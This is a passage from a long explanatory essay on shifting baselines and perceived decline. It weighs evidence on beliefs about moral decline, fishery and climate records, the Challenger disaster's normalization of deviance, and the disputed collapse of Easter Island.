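| Age 20 to the present | −0.68 | −0.73 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant. On average, people thought the decline began around the time they were born. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who each date the decline to around their own birth can't both be right.

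Mastroianni and Gilbert also concluded that Americans had reported moral decline at the same rate for 70 years. *Bad to worse?* (2026), a post on a social science blog, disputes this because their trend pools more than 70 different questions. A question about crime over the last eight years and one about neighbors' helpfulness over the last 25 will get different answers, so a change in what pollsters ask can hide a trend. Answers to one often-repeated question, about satisfaction with the country's direction in morals and ethics, clearly became more negative. Answers to another, about whether moral values were getting better or worse, showed no clear trend. This criticism doesn't affect the finding that most people believe in a decline, but it matters for the cause of that belief, because a constant bias can't explain why the belief would grow stronger.

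### Ratings of the present

If people had been getting less kind for decades, ratings of the present should have fallen from one survey to the next. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 US questions about current morality that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with 4,483,136 respondents between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variation in answers. In 33 samples from other countries, with 7,432,736 respondents, it explained less than 0.2 percent.

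Such small percentages can hide sizable changes. *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, picks out a question from the set about whether most people can be trusted. The share of Americans who said yes fell from about 45 to 30 percent in some 50 years, yet the year explained only about 0.8 percent of the variation. The two figures are consistent. If the share who say yes falls evenly by D over the period and averages p, the proportion of variation that the year explains is:

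R² ≈ D² / (12p(1 − p))

If trust fell by 15 percentage points around an average of 37.5 percent, R² would be only 0.8 percent, because people in any one year differ from each other far more than the average moves over time. Even an R² of 0.3 percent would be consistent with a fall of about 9 points. The blog post also points out that most of the questions cover only about 2000 to 2015. At 0.3 points a year, the pace of a 15-point fall over 50 years, trust would drop by 4.5 points in 15 years and R² would be just 0.07 percent. The surveys are better evidence against a steep decline, since a fall of half a standard deviation would produce an R² of about 2 percent.

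People can also adapt to a change in ways that keep their survey answers the same. In the 1960s, 34 percent of Americans were afraid to walk alone at night near their home, and recently 37 percent were, although by the blog post's figures violent crime is now about 2.5 times as common. One reason may be that many people moved to the suburbs when crime rose and felt as safe there as they had in the city.

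A more basic problem is that people's standards may move. In the lag model described earlier, someone living through a steady decline soon feels a constant shortfall. In every survey, this person would say that things are worse than they used to be but rate the present the same as last time. Those are Mastroianni and Gilbert's two main results, so a real decline judged against a moving baseline could have produced them.

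Mastroianni and Gilbert anticipated this objection. They agree that if people in Los Angeles called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, it would be wrong to conclude that traffic had not increased. But they reply that most of their questions were about specific behavior, such as whether the respondent had been mugged or had let a stranger go ahead in line in the past year, and that the answers to these did not change either. This is a good reply because a person's baseline has much less influence on whether they report a mugging than on whether they feel that others treat them with respect. It does not deal with the short time span, though.

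Laboratory games provide the closest thing to a long-term record of moral behavior. Yuan and colleagues found in 2022 that Americans' cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by exploiting the other, increased between 1956 and 2017. When Mastroianni and Gilbert asked people about this, most thought it had decreased. Games between strangers capture only a small part of morality, but researchers can count cooperative choices the same way in any decade. Together with the behavioral questions, these results make a steep general decline in everyday decency unlikely. A slow decline in some part of it, such as trustworthiness, remains possible.

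### Why the past looks better

Mastroianni and Gilbert's explanation combines two biases. People pay more attention to bad news about others, and the media supply plenty of it, so the present looks bad. People are also more likely to forget bad events than good ones, and the feelings attached to bad events fade faster, so the past looks good.

The best-known evidence for rosy retrospection comes from a 1997 study by Terence Mitchell and colleagues, who followed people through a tour of Europe, a Thanksgiving vacation and a three-week bicycle trip. People remembered these events more fondly than they had rated them at the time. The effect may not extend to memories of a whole society's morals, which are a much larger thing to remember than a vacation.

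If bad news about strangers is part of the cause, people should see less decline among those they know. Mastroianni and Gilbert tested this by asking 283 people to compare 2005 with 2020. Participants thought individuals in society at large had themselves become slightly less moral over that period (−0.15 points), while those in their own circle had become more moral (+0.23). They also thought younger people were less moral than the older people they had replaced, but the difference was smaller in their own circle (−0.23) than in society at large (−0.44).

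This evidence is weaker than the results about birth dates. Mastroianni and Gilbert excluded more than 200 of the original 500 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. When they put everyone back in, the overall perceived decline in society was no longer significant, though the perceived improvement in people's own circle still was. They also accept that people may have many other reasons to think well of their friends.

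Faded memories can't fully explain the results about birth dates either. Participants gave people who lived 40 years before their birth an average rating of 5.05, compared with 4.27 for people today. Nobody remembers a time before they were born, so that part of the advantage must have another source, such as family stories or guesses based on their earliest memories.

The Astral Codex Ten post suggests that each generation judges the world by the moral standards it grew up with. Someone who learned in the 1940s that morality meant going to church and staying chaste until marriage would see a real decline by those standards. This would explain why people date the decline to around their birth. The explanation works less well for questions about kindness and honesty, and Mastroianni and Gilbert deliberately left out topics such as church attendance, where people disagree about what is moral.

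Adults may also use themselves as a guide to the past. *Kids these days* (Protzko and Schooler, 2019) found, in five preregistered studies with 3,458 US adults, that people believed young people were in decline on three traits, especially traits the adults had themselves. Intelligent adults were particularly likely to think that young people had become less intelligent, well-read adults that young people enjoyed reading less, and authoritarian adults that young people respected their elders less.

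Protzko and Schooler propose that people project their present selves onto the children of the past, so a well-read adult assumes that children used to read a lot. In a follow-up, *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* (2022), they extend this idea to bad traits, predicting that adults who do not feel entitled will think children used to be less entitled too. All the adults were judging the same generation, so a real change in children can't by itself explain why the adults disagreed. But the adults need not have misremembered anything. A well-read adult may accurately remember well-read childhood friends but wrongly treat them as typical.

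People's picture of the distant past is also easy to change. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in the United States and Britain talk to a language model and guess its moral judgments, for example on a married woman taking a job when her husband could support her. About half used a model trained only on text from before 1930, and the rest used a current one. The table shows how highly participants thought people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a seven-point scale.

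| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-1930 model | 5.49 | 4.66 |
| Current model | 5.54 | 5.39 |

Neither group's ratings of people today changed significantly, so the perceived decline disappeared in the first group only because its members came to think less highly of the past. Yakura and colleagues caution that the old model does not show what people in 1930 believed, so the new ratings are not necessarily more accurate. They measured the change straight after the session, which typically took 22 minutes, and it may not have lasted.

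### When bad examples become rarer

People can also fail to notice that a problem has shrunk. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some students. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had not called blue at the start. Students who saw a stable mix did not change their answers. This study had only 21 participants, but Levari and colleagues found the same effect in further experiments, even when they told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, paid them to be consistent, or made the change abrupt.

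More complex judgments shifted in the same way. When threatening faces became rarer in a series of 800, people began to call neutral faces threatening more often. When unethical proposals became rarer in a series of 240, people acting as research ethics reviewers rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe an explanation based on Parducci's range-frequency theory. Suppose that people score each dot by averaging its position in the color range, from 0 for the most purple to 1 for the bluest, and the share of other dots it outranks in blueness, and that they call it blue if it scores above 0.5. With an even spread of colors, the boundary is at position 0.5. If only 6 percent of the dots come from the blue half, as at the end of some of these experiments, a dot at 0.35 outranks about 65 percent of the others and scores 0.5,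 so the boundary moves to 0.35. The true share of blue dots would then have dropped from 50 to 6 percent, but people would still call about 35 percent of the dots blue. The equal weights are an assumption, so the real shift may be smaller.

The effect also runs in reverse. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. If insults became rarer, people might start to count milder remarks as insults and miss some of the improvement. They might also stop counting mild insults if insults became more common, and so miss some of the decline, which would be a shifting baseline. In both cases they would underestimate the change. Concept change can hide an improvement, but it can't make the improvement look like a decline without something else, such as a rosy memory.

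Independent evidence on concept change is mixed. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page where researchers propose studies for replication, lists the 2018 experiments as still needing collaborators to repeat them. Albrecht and Spektor cite later studies that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's. In *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, people searching for objects missed the rarer ones more often, whether or not they were threatening, which is roughly the opposite of seeing threats in neutral faces. People who judge the morals of their society never learn whether they were right, and *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites evidence that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people get that feedback after each answer.

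### What an older person's word is worth

If the baseline has shifted, we would expect an older person like Marit to say that the fishing used to be better. We would expect the same if the decline is illusory, so her saying it is weak evidence for either explanation.

Suppose 90 percent of older people say things used to be better when they really were, and 70 percent say so when nothing has changed. If a decline and no change were equally likely beforehand, Marit's report that the fishing used to be better raises the probability of a decline only from 50 to 56 percent. If she had said it was no better in her youth, the probability would have dropped to 25 percent. A report that goes against the usual bias is more informative. Asking ten more people may add little if they all share the same bias.

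Comparing old and young people's accounts does not show whether a decline is real. In one of Mastroianni and Gilbert's studies, older people perceived a larger total decline than younger people, but only because they were looking back over more years. The perceived decline per year was the same. Old fishers could therefore report more decline than young ones whether or not the catch has fallen.

A lack of complaints is ambiguous too. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I didnt grow up with is dangerous*, recall Socrates' warning that writing would make learners forgetful, and remark that hardly anyone complains about writing today. Socrates may have been wrong, or people may remember less than they would have without writing and not miss an ability they never had.

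Only an independent record that covers the period in question and uses the same standard throughout can distinguish unnoticed decline from imagined decline. A harbor scale provides a more constant standard than an old opinion poll, because the people polled had baselines of their own. Such records supported what the older people said about Britain's garden birds but contradicted most people's belief that cooperation had declined.

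### Where each error is more likely

Some conditions may favor one error over the other. The table lists three comparisons that follow from the proposed mechanisms.

| Comparison | May favor illusory decline | May favor a shifting baseline | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose lives | Society at large | One's own surroundings | Partly, for illusory decline |
| Source of knowledge | News and hearsay | Direct daily experience | Not directly |
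| Kind of quantity | Evaluative, such as kindness | Countable, if nobody keeps count | Not directly |

Mastroianni and Gilbert tested only the first comparison, and both the group being judged and the source of participants' knowledge changed at once. People know their own circle directly and society largely through the media, so the study can't show which difference mattered. It also measured perceived moral change and had no record of how the participants' friends had actually behaved.

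Other results show that these are at most tendencies. The herders in Pakistan overreported drought despite their direct experience, while news of record temperatures seems to have made Americans' beliefs about heat more accurate. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be counted, yet people wrongly thought it had fallen.

In a proper test, researchers would ask the same people about several things with good records, some of which have improved, some declined and some stayed the same. People with shifting baselines would underestimate change in both directions. People prone to illusory decline would also report a decline where the record was flat. Researchers could then compare things people knew from experience with things they knew from the news, and ask for a number in some questions and a judgment in others.

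## How records and organizations keep or lose a baseline

A test like that needs good records, and for most of the past nobody kept any. Historical ecologists try to fill the gap by reconstructing earlier environments from old catch logs, archives, bones and sediments. *Bones, shells and baselines*, an article on marine management, also describes newer methods, such as identifying which animals lived in a past period from traces of their DNA. Its questions include how many whales an ocean can sustain and what a seabed looks like if nobody has trawled it for centuries. A survey of today's heavily fished seas can't answer either question.

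### Ear bones and old catches

Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Shifting Baselines*, used ear bones to trace where New Zealand snapper have lived over the past 800 years. A fish's ear bone grows by a thin layer each day, and the chemistry of each layer depends partly on the surrounding water. The researchers sliced the bones and used a laser to measure the elements from core to edge, which gave them a rough history of each fish's movements. They compared these histories using dynamic time warping, an algorithm that can match two sequences even if they run at different speeds. The table shows where the bones came from.

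| Period | Source | Ear bones |
|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th century | Māori refuse heaps | 15 |
| 15th century | Māori refuse heaps | 43 |
| 17th–18th century | Māori refuse heap | 5 |
| 1975 | Commercial fishing | 20 |
| 2016–2020 | Recreational fishing | 130 |

The older snapper made more use of estuaries, where the water is less salty, while the later ones kept to saltier habitats. Lilkendey and colleagues date the change to New Zealand's industrialization. Steam trawling began there in 1882, and the area of productive land in use grew from about 8 million hectares in 1870 to 17 million in 1911.

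Researchers can't date the change precisely from the bones, because none come from between the 18th century and 1975, and only five come from the two centuries before that. The people catching the fish also changed, so part of the difference may come from where they fished. The study examined habitat, so it doesn't show how many snapper there used to be. Still, the bones provide evidence of where snapper swam in the 15th century, which no living person could remember. Lilkendey and colleagues suggest that conservationists could treat the return of snapper to the estuaries as a sign of successful restoration.

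Catch records give more information about abundance. In *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline syndrome*, Plumeridge and Roberts (2017) collected testimony about the Dogger Bank from British government inquiries that reported between 1866 and 1893. A fish merchant told the first inquiry that boats used to catch 150 or even 200 stone of halibut in a day, but might now take six days to catch 100. That is about 17 stone a day, a fall of 89 to 92 percent.

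Plumeridge and Roberts also compared historical catches with modern ones:

| | Earlier catch | Average catch, 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Cod | 5,287 tonnes in 1913 | 114 tonnes a year |
| Halibut | 1.2 tonnes in a day for one vessel in 1840 | 2.1 tonnes a year for all vessels |

At the 1840 rate, one vessel would have needed two days to match the whole fleet's modern yearly catch of halibut.

These comparisons are rough. The modern figures cover only the UK part of the bank and leave out fish that foreign boats landed abroad. Catches also depend on quotas and on which fish crews target, so a 98 percent drop in cod landings does not mean 98 percent of the cod have gone. The witnesses who complained of a decline in the 1860s mostly fished with lines and wanted the government to restrict trawling, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Plumeridge and Roberts reply that people from different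 places gave similar accounts. The decline was also so steep that moderate exaggeration would not change the conclusion. Even if the merchant's figure of 150 stone for the old halibut catch was double the true amount, the fall would still have been 78 percent.

### Drought and flood in the Chinese archives

Written records can reflect a shifting baseline if the writers judged each year against the few decades before it. In *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in official histories, local gazetteers and diaries from China's Yellow River Basin. They compared reports of drought and flood from 1470 to 1900 with tree rings, which reflect how wet the summers were but don't depend on a writer's judgment.

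The researchers sorted both the archive and tree-ring series into five levels, from severe dry to severe wet. In the archives, a report of heavy rain or a long drought usually counted as moderate, but it counted as severe if it also described terrible consequences for people. The archive series covers 208 of the 431 years. The two series matched exactly in 39 percent of those years, compared with about 24 percent expected by chance. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.18.

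Much of the disagreement may arise because tree rings are an imperfect record of rainfall. When Song and colleagues compared the tree rings with measured rainfall for 1901–2000, the agreement was hardly better (τ = 0.21).

For the main test, they recalculated each year's tree-ring value relative to the years just before it:

adjusted value = (this year's value − average of the last w years) / standard deviation of the last w years

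Suppose a summer scores −0.5, or half a standard deviation drier than the long-term average, which is moderately dry on the study's scale. If the previous 30 years averaged −0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the adjusted value is +0.5, which is moderately wet. A writer who had known only those 30 years might well have called the summer wet. If most writers judged this way, the archives should match the adjusted values better than the original ones.

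Over the whole period, the best choice of w raised τ only slightly, by 5.4 percent, from 0.190 to about 0.200. When Song and colleagues repeated the test on 200-year stretches, the best windows averaged 33 years and the improvement reached 19.7 percent. They interpret a window of 20 to 40 years as the span of a generation's memory. That window is much longer than the two to eight years in the Twitter study, though people writing a chronicle may well think further back than people posting about the weather.

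An improvement of 0.01 is weak evidence, because anyone who tries many windows will probably find one that helps a little by chance. The 200-year stretches also start only 20 years apart, so each shares 180 years with the next, and the tests on them are far from independent.

In a second analysis, the researchers examined the 126 years in which the two series disagreed. The archives tended to overstate a drought or flood when the tree rings showed it to be slightly worse than an earlier event of the same level. This pattern was clearest when the researchers compared each event with the second most recent event of the same level, with five of eight comparisons statistically significant. When they used the most recent one, which people should have remembered best, only one comparison was significant.

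Some of these comparisons use only one or two years of data, and Song and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. Their simulations of what chance would produce also covered 431 years instead of 208. In one case, they compared a single real year with simulated averages over roughly a dozen years. Averages vary less than single years, so the real result looks more unusual than it is.

Song and colleagues then built a computer model of people who recorded unusual weather and died by age 40. In one version, people judged each year against their own lifetime, and in another, against the whole shared archive. Only the first version produced a best window of about one generation. Short memories could therefore have caused the pattern, but the researchers had built the lifespan into the model, and the best window grew in proportion to it.

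The idea remains plausible, and some of the documents explicitly compare conditions with those of earlier years. In October 1746, one writer reported that the Tao River "has risen and swelled more than in previous years". A historian who reads such reports as measurements on a fixed scale could miss a slow change in the climate. The study covers a single region, and the people who graded the documents could see the tree-ring data, so it needs repeating elsewhere with graders who can't see such data.

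### Targets based on a degraded state

A good record doesn't help if people set targets without using it. In 2012 the Joint Nature Conservation Committee, which advises the UK government, assessed the Dogger Bank using data from the previous ten years. An intergovernmental group planning fishing zones there also used recent surveys as its baseline. The group admitted that it did not know enough about the condition it should aim for, so its members had not simply mistaken the present for normal.

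Historical sources would have been more helpful for some parts of the ecosystem than others. The UK's objectives concern the seabed, and the earliest samples of seabed animals that Plumeridge and Roberts found date from the 1920s, after decades of intensive trawling. The testimony is much better on fish, which the objectives leave out, an omission Plumeridge and Roberts consider a serious failing. They also knew of no proposal to protect any of Dogger Bank from trawls and dredges. The *Dogger Bank SAC Decision Document* describes a consultation the UK's Marine Management Organisation has since held on measures to manage fishing there.

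Experiments can start from a degraded state too. Before officials reopened part of a protected area off Wales to scallop dredging, a study found that the seabed recovered quickly from experimental dredging. But commercial boats had dredged the same area only five years earlier. Sheehan and Attrill (2025), in *Behind the headlines*, compare this kind of problem to measuring the damage a bulldozer does to a flower bed that bulldozers have already crossed. The Welsh study could show how dredging affects a previously dredged seabed, but not an intact one.

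In *Recovering what?*, an article for the British Academy, Gilchrist, Glentworth and Thornhill (2025) distinguish personal shifting baselines from institutional ones, in which laws and policies adopt a degraded state as the reference point. Their main example is the UK's national parks, where only 6 percent of the land is effectively managed for nature. Grazing, burning and cutting have shaped the Peak District's heather moorland, yet 75 percent of visitors in one survey said that its "naturalness" was a key reason for coming. Gilchrist and colleagues argue that policies preserve the familiar scenery and that visitors come to regard it as natural, which strengthens support for the policies.

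They assemble this loop from separate studies and do not measure it. Visitors may call a moor natural because it has no buildings. Landowners may also defend the present state for reasons other than forgetting, since an owner can know that trees once covered a hillside and still prefer it bare. More than 85 percent of the land in UK national parks is private, and a small number of owners, many of whom manage their estates for sport, have great influence over its use.

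Scientific knowledge can also lose its baseline. Ecologists thought that nightingales and purple emperor butterflies needed dense woodland, but both became much more common on the Knepp Estate in England after free-roaming grazing animals opened up the vegetation. When a species survives only in second-rate habitat, even careful field records will make that habitat look like the one it prefers.

### How a warning became normal

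An organization can also lose a baseline while keeping excellent records. The best-known case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which led the sociologist Diane Vaughan to develop the idea of normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes her account and applies it to AI companies.

On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued in an emergency teleconference with NASA against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the O-rings sealing the joints of the solid rocket boosters could fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

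Engineers had known for years that the O-rings were eroding in flight and had openly documented it. But each time a shuttle came back safely, people at NASA and Thiokol took this as further evidence that the erosion was acceptable. Engineers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but the launch schedule had slipped several times, and the pressure to fly gradually reversed the burden of proof. By 1986, anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

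Suppose a seal's design allows no erosion, and successive flights show 0.5 mm, 1 mm and 1.5 mm. If managers accept as much erosion as the last safe flight had, each new reading is only 0.5 mm worse than what they have already accepted, even though the third exceeds the design limit by 1.5 mm. These figures are invented, but the reasoning is the same, and it gives too much weight to a run of good luck. A shuttle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each flight would still have about a 38 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely.

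This differs from the forgetting in the fishing village. Elin would correct her baseline if someone showed her the harbor record and she believed it. The *Challenger* engineers had collected the record themselves, so showing it to them again would have changed little. The organization had come to accept more erosion.

In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely believed that it was safe, whereas in the more familiar explanation managers knowingly gamble with safety to save time or money. Punishment would not deter people who do not think they are breaking a rule. But sincerity is hard to establish afterwards, and the Thiokol engineers' objections the night before the launch show that not everyone had accepted the new standard.

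Organizations sometimes have good reasons to relax standards. Experience may show that the original limit was too strict, and until something goes wrong, this can look the same as normalization of deviance. One way to tell them apart is to check for evidence supporting the new limit besides the lack of a disaster. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. They acknowledge that their own cases, all famous failures, show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

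### What keeps a baseline in place

These cases are too few to show which safeguards matter most, but a fixed reference date is clearly one of them. The UK's Environment Act of 2021 requires the decline in species abundance to stop by 2030, and abundance to rise 10 percent above its 2030 level by 2042. If abundance falls by 1.2 percent a year from 2022 to 2030, it will drop by about 9 percent, and a 10 percent rise will only return it to its 2022 level. A steeper decline before 2030 would make the target easier to meet. Gilchrist and colleagues cite an analysis that found the target would achieve very little compared with 2022. A reference date in the past avoids this problem, although someone still has to choose it.

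People also need to measure the right thing repeatedly. The commissioners who heard the line fishers' complaints in the 1860s decided that the supply of fish was not shrinking, because total landings were still rising. But the fleet was growing and the trawlers were moving onto new grounds. If each boat catches half as much and there are three times as many boats, landings rise by 50 percent while the fish become scarcer. One merchant had told the inquiry that the total had not decreased but that "each boat gets less".

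In 1900 a parliamentary committee drew a different conclusion from similar figures. The total flatfish catch had stayed nearly the same for some years, although the fleet had become far more powerful and covered a much larger area. The committee had no record of the original stock, but it compared the catch with the effort needed to get it and concluded that the old fishing grounds were badly depleted. Scientists from Germany's Senckenberg institute now monitor the Dogger Bank's amphipods, small crustaceans that are sensitive to trawling. According to *Senckenberg dogger bank long-term monitoring*, such work is important for judging whether conservation succeeds, though it cannot show what lived there before the trawlers came.

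Finally, someone who does not benefit from a lower standard has to read the record. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to do this for the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019 after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down. But as Barkett and colleagues describe, Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the safety analysis. When the agency's own engineers raised concerns about the certification, their managers overruled them. So an independent reader also needs enough authority to act on the record.

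## Creeping normality and the case of Easter Island

The people of Easter Island had no books, so they could learn about the island's past only from people's memories. In *Easter's End* (1995), a *Discover* magazine article, Jared Diamond called this the crucial difference between them and modern societies, which can read about other people's mistakes. Easter Island is probably the most famous example of creeping normality. It is probably also one of the hardest to check, because the islanders left no account of how they saw their forest while it was disappearing.

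Easter Island, which its Polynesian inhabitants call Rapa Nui, covers 164 km² and lies more than 1,900 km from the nearest inhabited island. When the Dutch explorer Jacob Roggeveen arrived in 1722, he found withered grassland and canoes so leaky that their crews spent half their time bailing. He also found giant stone statues and could not understand how people without thick timber or strong ropes had raised them. Visitors in the 18th century estimated the population at between 1,500 and 3,000.

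### Diamond's account of the last palm

John Flenley and Sarah King identified pollen in the island's sediments layer by layer and found that a forest had covered the island for at least 30,000 years before people came. Its most common tree was a large palm that is now extinct. Diamond dated the first settlers to about the year 400 and thought that deforestation was well under way by 800. In his account, the palm died out soon after 1400, and porpoise bones disappeared from the refuse heaps around 1500 because the islanders could no longer build seagoing canoes. The population began to crash around 1700 and fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former size.

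Diamond then asked what the islanders were thinking when they cut down the last palm, and suspected that they gave it little thought. In any one year, people might clear one wood while young trees grew back on an abandoned garden elsewhere. Only older people who remembered their childhoods could have recognized the difference, and their children could not have understood their stories. Palms had lost their economic importance long before someone felled the last one that bore fruit. After that, people were clearing smaller and smaller saplings, and Diamond wrote that "no one would have noticed the felling of the last small palm."

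This account combines creeping normality with generational amnesia, since the older people still know what the island used to look like. In the same passage, however, Diamond wrote that carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs, whose jobs depended on deforestation, would have overridden anyone who warned about it, which implies that somebody had noticed it.

Chapter 14 of *Collapse* puts these two explanations in separate categories. Creeping normality is a failure to perceive a problem, while overruling the people who warn about it is a failure to try to solve it. Diamond's sequence also includes failing to anticipate a problem and trying to solve one without success. Diamond argues that people may fail to anticipate a problem because they have never met it, have forgotten the last time it happened, or reason from a false analogy. In the lecture that preceded the book, Diamond described an attempted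 solution that might have come too late. Tasmania's government debated until about June 2002 before it paid to get rid of 32 foxes, just before a breeding season that could have increased their number to 128.

A society can suffer from both creeping normality and overruled warnings, but the two need different remedies. Better records might help people notice a problem but would do little about chiefs who benefit from it.

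### Was there a collapse before 1722?

If the loss of the forest did not lead to a disaster, there is much less to explain by saying that the islanders failed to notice it. In the usual version of the collapse story, about 15,000 people lived on the island before famine and war killed most of them in the 1600s. Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, two leading critics of this story, think the population was never that large and did not crash until after Europeans came.

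The islanders set their statues on stone platforms called ahu, and in the older account they stopped building these around 1600. DiNapoli, Reith and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A model-based approach to the tempo of “collapse”* by combining radiocarbon dates with the order in which builders had added the parts of each platform. The dates came from earlier excavations at 11 sites, according to Scientific American. Construction increased rapidly at some point between the early 14th and mid-15th centuries and then continued at a steady rate past 1722. This is evidence against a sudden end to the island's traditions, but a smaller population could have kept building.

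Archaeologists also roughly estimate population from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period, because more people leave behind more charcoal and refuse. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* compares four models of population growth, some of which let climate or forest cover affect the population. None of the fitted models produces a collapse before contact. But the researchers could not tell which model was best, partly because they had so few dates, which would also make a modest decline hard to detect.

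Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, came to a different conclusion from the same kind of evidence. Their models, which include feedbacks between climate, population and ecology, show declines. The researchers attribute these to a changing climate, which reduced the number of people the island could support and the food available per person.

Researchers have also estimated how many people the island's farmers could have fed. The islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where stones sheltered the plants from the wind, kept the soil moist and added nutrients. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, surveyed some of these gardens on the ground and used them to train a machine learning model. They then used the model to search satellite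 images taken in short-wave infrared light, which separates different soils and minerals better than visible light does. They found only 0.76 km² of gardens, whereas an earlier satellite study had estimated between 4.9 and 21.1 km². They calculated that these gardens could have supported at most 3,901 people, not far above the number that Europeans reported.

That calculation appears to contain a tenfold error. An area of 0.76 km² is 76 hectares, but the population figures are based on 760. The table shows the effect, using the most generous assumption about yields.

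| Land used in the calculation | Hectares | People supported |
|---|---|---|
| All land available for gardens, from earlier work | 3,134 | 16,089 |
| Area in the new study's population table | 760 | 3,901 |
| Area that the new study measured | 76 | 390 |

The smaller figure for the area of the rock gardens is probably right, because Davis and colleagues also describe the area as about one-fifth of the lowest earlier estimate. Archaeology's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* also gives 185 acres, or 75 hectares. But the island had far more than 390 people in 1722, so most of their food must have come from outside the rock gardens. That would make the area of surviving gardens a poor guide to how many people once lived there.

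The measured area is also sensitive to small errors, since gardens cover less than half a percent of the island. If the model mistook 1 percent of the remaining land for gardens, the estimate would grow by 1.6 km², twice the reported total. Davis and colleagues removed obvious mistakes by hand.

Other researchers think the study missed gardens. Bower (2024), in *New study challenges the idea that Rapa Nui islanders caused an ‘ecocide’*, quotes Christopher Stevenson, who worked on the earlier estimates. He says the training data came from near the coast and the model missed gardens on the slopes of the largest volcano. Sarah Sherwood and Jo Anne Van Tilburg have found signs of crops at an inland carving site, where the soil was fertile enough to grow them without rocks. They add that nobody knows whether the islanders used all the gardens at the same time.

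The best evidence against a large collapse is genetic, and it comes from a team separate from Hunt and Lipo, who co-authored both the platform study and the garden study. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024), Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to Paris in the 1870s and 1930s. These islanders were probably born before the 1860s, so their ancestors would have lived through any crash in the 1600s.

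A population crash leaves traces in the DNA of the survivors' descendants. Genetic variants at different places on a chromosome stay more linked in a small population than in a large one, and geneticists can use the pattern of links to estimate when a population was small. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues estimated that the island's population was smallest about 28 generations before these people were born, which they associate with the island's settlement, and that it grew steadily afterwards.

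To check whether they would have detected a second crash, the researchers simulated genomes under many possible population histories. The real genomes best fitted histories without a second crash. They did not fit histories in which only 10 to 50 percent of the islanders survived one, a range that includes the fall Diamond described. A smaller loss remains possible. The genomes might not reveal the starvation of a third of the population, though that would have been a catastrophe for the islanders.

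Defenders of the collapse account can therefore still make a reasonable case for a smaller disaster. Besides the models from Lima and colleagues, they can point to a long drought that began around 1550. Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025) describes how researchers reconstructed 800 years of rainfall from the hydrogen in leaf waxes taken from wetland and crater lake sediments. The data set for *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* estimates that average rainfall between 1550 and 1720 was 600 to 800 mm a year lower than in the previous three centuries. That loss would have hurt farmers who depended on rain, although the Climate School rejects the word "collapse" and presents the islanders as having adapted.

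Diamond's other signs of disorder are harder to date to before European contact. He dates the spear points and daggers that litter the island to the 1600s and 1700s, a period that includes Roggeveen's visit. He says rival clans began to topple each other's statues around 1770, nearly 50 years after that visit. Everyone agrees about what happened in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders and smallpox then killed most of the rest, leaving only about 110 people.

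### What removed the forest

Researchers agree that Easter Island's palms disappeared, but disagree about how much of this was due to people and how much to the Polynesian rats that came with them. About 15 million palms grew on the island before people arrived, according to Archaeology's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025), and by 1722 only a few isolated trees remained.

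Diamond gave rats part of the blame in 1995. Researchers had found dozens of old palm nuts in the island's caves, all chewed too badly by rats to sprout. Hunt and Lipo (2025) give rats a much larger part in *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui*. In their model, the rat population can reach 11.2 million within 47 years, and the palms can no longer replace themselves once rats eat 95 percent of the nuts.

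The simulated maximum of 11.2 million rats would mean about 680 per hectare, or three rats for every four palms. The effect of losing 95 percent of the nuts also depends on how many seedlings survive. If a palm dropped 10,000 nuts in its lifetime, the rats would leave 500, and only one of those would have to mature for the forest to maintain itself. Hunt and Lipo also cite excavations at Anakena, where rat remains became 93 percent less common over time. They argue that this contradicts the idea that people resorted to eating rats when better food ran out.

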